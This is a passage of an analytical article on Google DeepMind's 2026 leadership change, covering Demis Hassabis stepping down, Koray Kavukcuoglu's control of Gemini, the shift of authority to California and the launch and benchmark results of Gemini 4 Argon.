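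Even so, the timing may not have been his choice. A company that had planned the change for a year would normally prepare its staff, and would be unlikely to choose a week when its main model was two months late and its chief scientist was leaving. Albergotti's sources were close to Hassabis and had a reason to present his exit as dignified. Most likely, Hassabis had been withdrawing for years and the delays made Pichai want to settle the arrangement quickly, although no witness has described Pichai asking him to go.

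Even if Hassabis alone decided to step down as chief executive, the laboratory lost some independence when he did, because only Pichai could decide to leave the post empty.

The missed deadlines are also hard to blame on Hassabis alone. Five of Cai's sources said that by August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the development of Google's models for more than a year. That includes at least part of the period when, according to the engineers, Google neglected coding. Pichai therefore gave full charge of Gemini to someone who had already been close to the problem. One of Cai's sources said Brin backed Kavukcuoglu, and a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had handled Google's internal politics well.

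### Google's denial

Google told Nolan that power was not moving to Mountain View. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the unit's leadership would stay in London, and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google has also just opened a large new office in London.

This is accurate about buildings and probably about most of the staff, but much less accurate about decisions. Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions, and he works in California. Cai writes that Kavukcuoglu moved from London in 2025, while *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Straits Times, puts the move in 2026. The earlier date is more likely, because the Financial Times gives it too. Sebastian Borgeaud, who worked on Gopher and Chinchilla and now heads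 an important coding project, has also moved from Britain to California. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a dozen people, including current and former staff, told the Financial Times that the change was a fundamental reordering that concentrates power in California.

Since the merger, researchers on two continents had found it slow to make decisions together across an eight-hour time difference, which frustrated people at both ends. Putting the leaders in one place was a reasonable way to fix this. Google could have gathered them in London, but its cloud, search and chip teams are mostly in California, and so are Pichai and Brin.

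Authority went to Pichai and to Kavukcuoglu, the manager he had chosen. This was not a victory for the old Google Brain over DeepMind, since Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, while Dean, Le and Shazeer, who all left in 2026, had built their careers in Google's own research teams. Independent research lost protectors in both places. Three people told Cai that staff under Dean, Vinyals and the others had been unusually free to do research unconnected with training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those projects.

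### Gemini 4

Google announced its next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the change of leader, and seems to have skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes it as Google's first model above the Flash class in over seven months and compares it with the previous one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon scored 53 on the firm's index, which combines many tests. This was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it put Google back among the top three laboratories.

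The largest gains were in the area the engineers had complained about. On Terminal Bench 4, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Google's score rose from about 4% to 57%. Two Claude models from Anthropic scored 64% and 60%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as one for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" and did not mention chat or search.

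Argon went on general sale on 13 October. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives Google's figures for its own engineers. Those who used Argon submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and later had to withdraw nearly a third less of their code. The Chrome browser team used Argon to untangle a folder of about 6 million lines in weeks, a job the team had expected to take months. Google did not publish a comparison with engineers who used another company's model, so the figures are weak evidence of how Argon ranks, but they suggest that the coding gap had narrowed a good deal.

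Google was already training Gemini 4 when Kavukcuoglu took over as head, so he can take only part of the credit in that role. But he had been overseeing the models since 2025, so he can take more of the credit for that work and also shares the blame for the delay.

By 2 December Google had added more models, including Gemini 4 Carbon for difficult reasoning, Gemini 4 Hydrogen for fast everyday coding, and Genie 4, the next version of its world generator. 凤凰网 describes the laboratory as having turned into a factory for AI products, though it cautions against crediting the August changes for the busy autumn. According to its summary of a 29 November Financial Times report, Kavukcuoglu's two jobs help him coordinate the chip, cloud and product teams and settle disputes over TPUs. Cloud managers had hoped for this in August. Kavukcuoglu had been their main contact at the laboratory even before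 he moved to California.

### What the laboratory got in return

Hassabis made something like a trade in 2023, but he had little independence left to offer. Google had ended the separation talks two years earlier, and DeepMind's income came from Alphabet. DeepMind still had a separate name, a separate culture and the freedom to choose its own projects. Pichai could have ordered the merger with Google Brain without Hassabis's agreement, but Hassabis had reportedly considered leaving and might have taken good people with him. In exchange for the little he gave up, Hassabis got the top job, Google Brain's researchers and, within two years, the Gemini app.

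Google merged the laboratories because of ChatGPT, so commercial pressure explains why the bargain was offered. It also explains much of what the unit then worked on. It explains London's loss of authority less well, because Hassabis gave up part of that authority himself by handing over Gemini while he still had the post.

Hassabis made a lasting concession in return for authority that Pichai could take back. DeepMind cannot easily become a separate laboratory again, because its people, code and chips are now mixed with Google's. His authority over Google's AI came with his job, and when he left the job it passed to the next person Pichai chose. The trade has worked out better if the laboratory means the people who built it, because Kavukcuoglu, one of its early researchers, now has more power across Google's chips, cloud and products than Hassabis ever had. But he holds that power as Pichai's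 deputy, and there is no sign that he wants to use it to make the laboratory more independent.

Hassabis came to prefer influence inside Google to an outside board, but that influence has also weakened. He keeps his access to Pichai and will work with him on AGI strategy. Pichai's message also gives him the task of "advising across models and research", but Kavukcuoglu is free to ignore his advice on the models.
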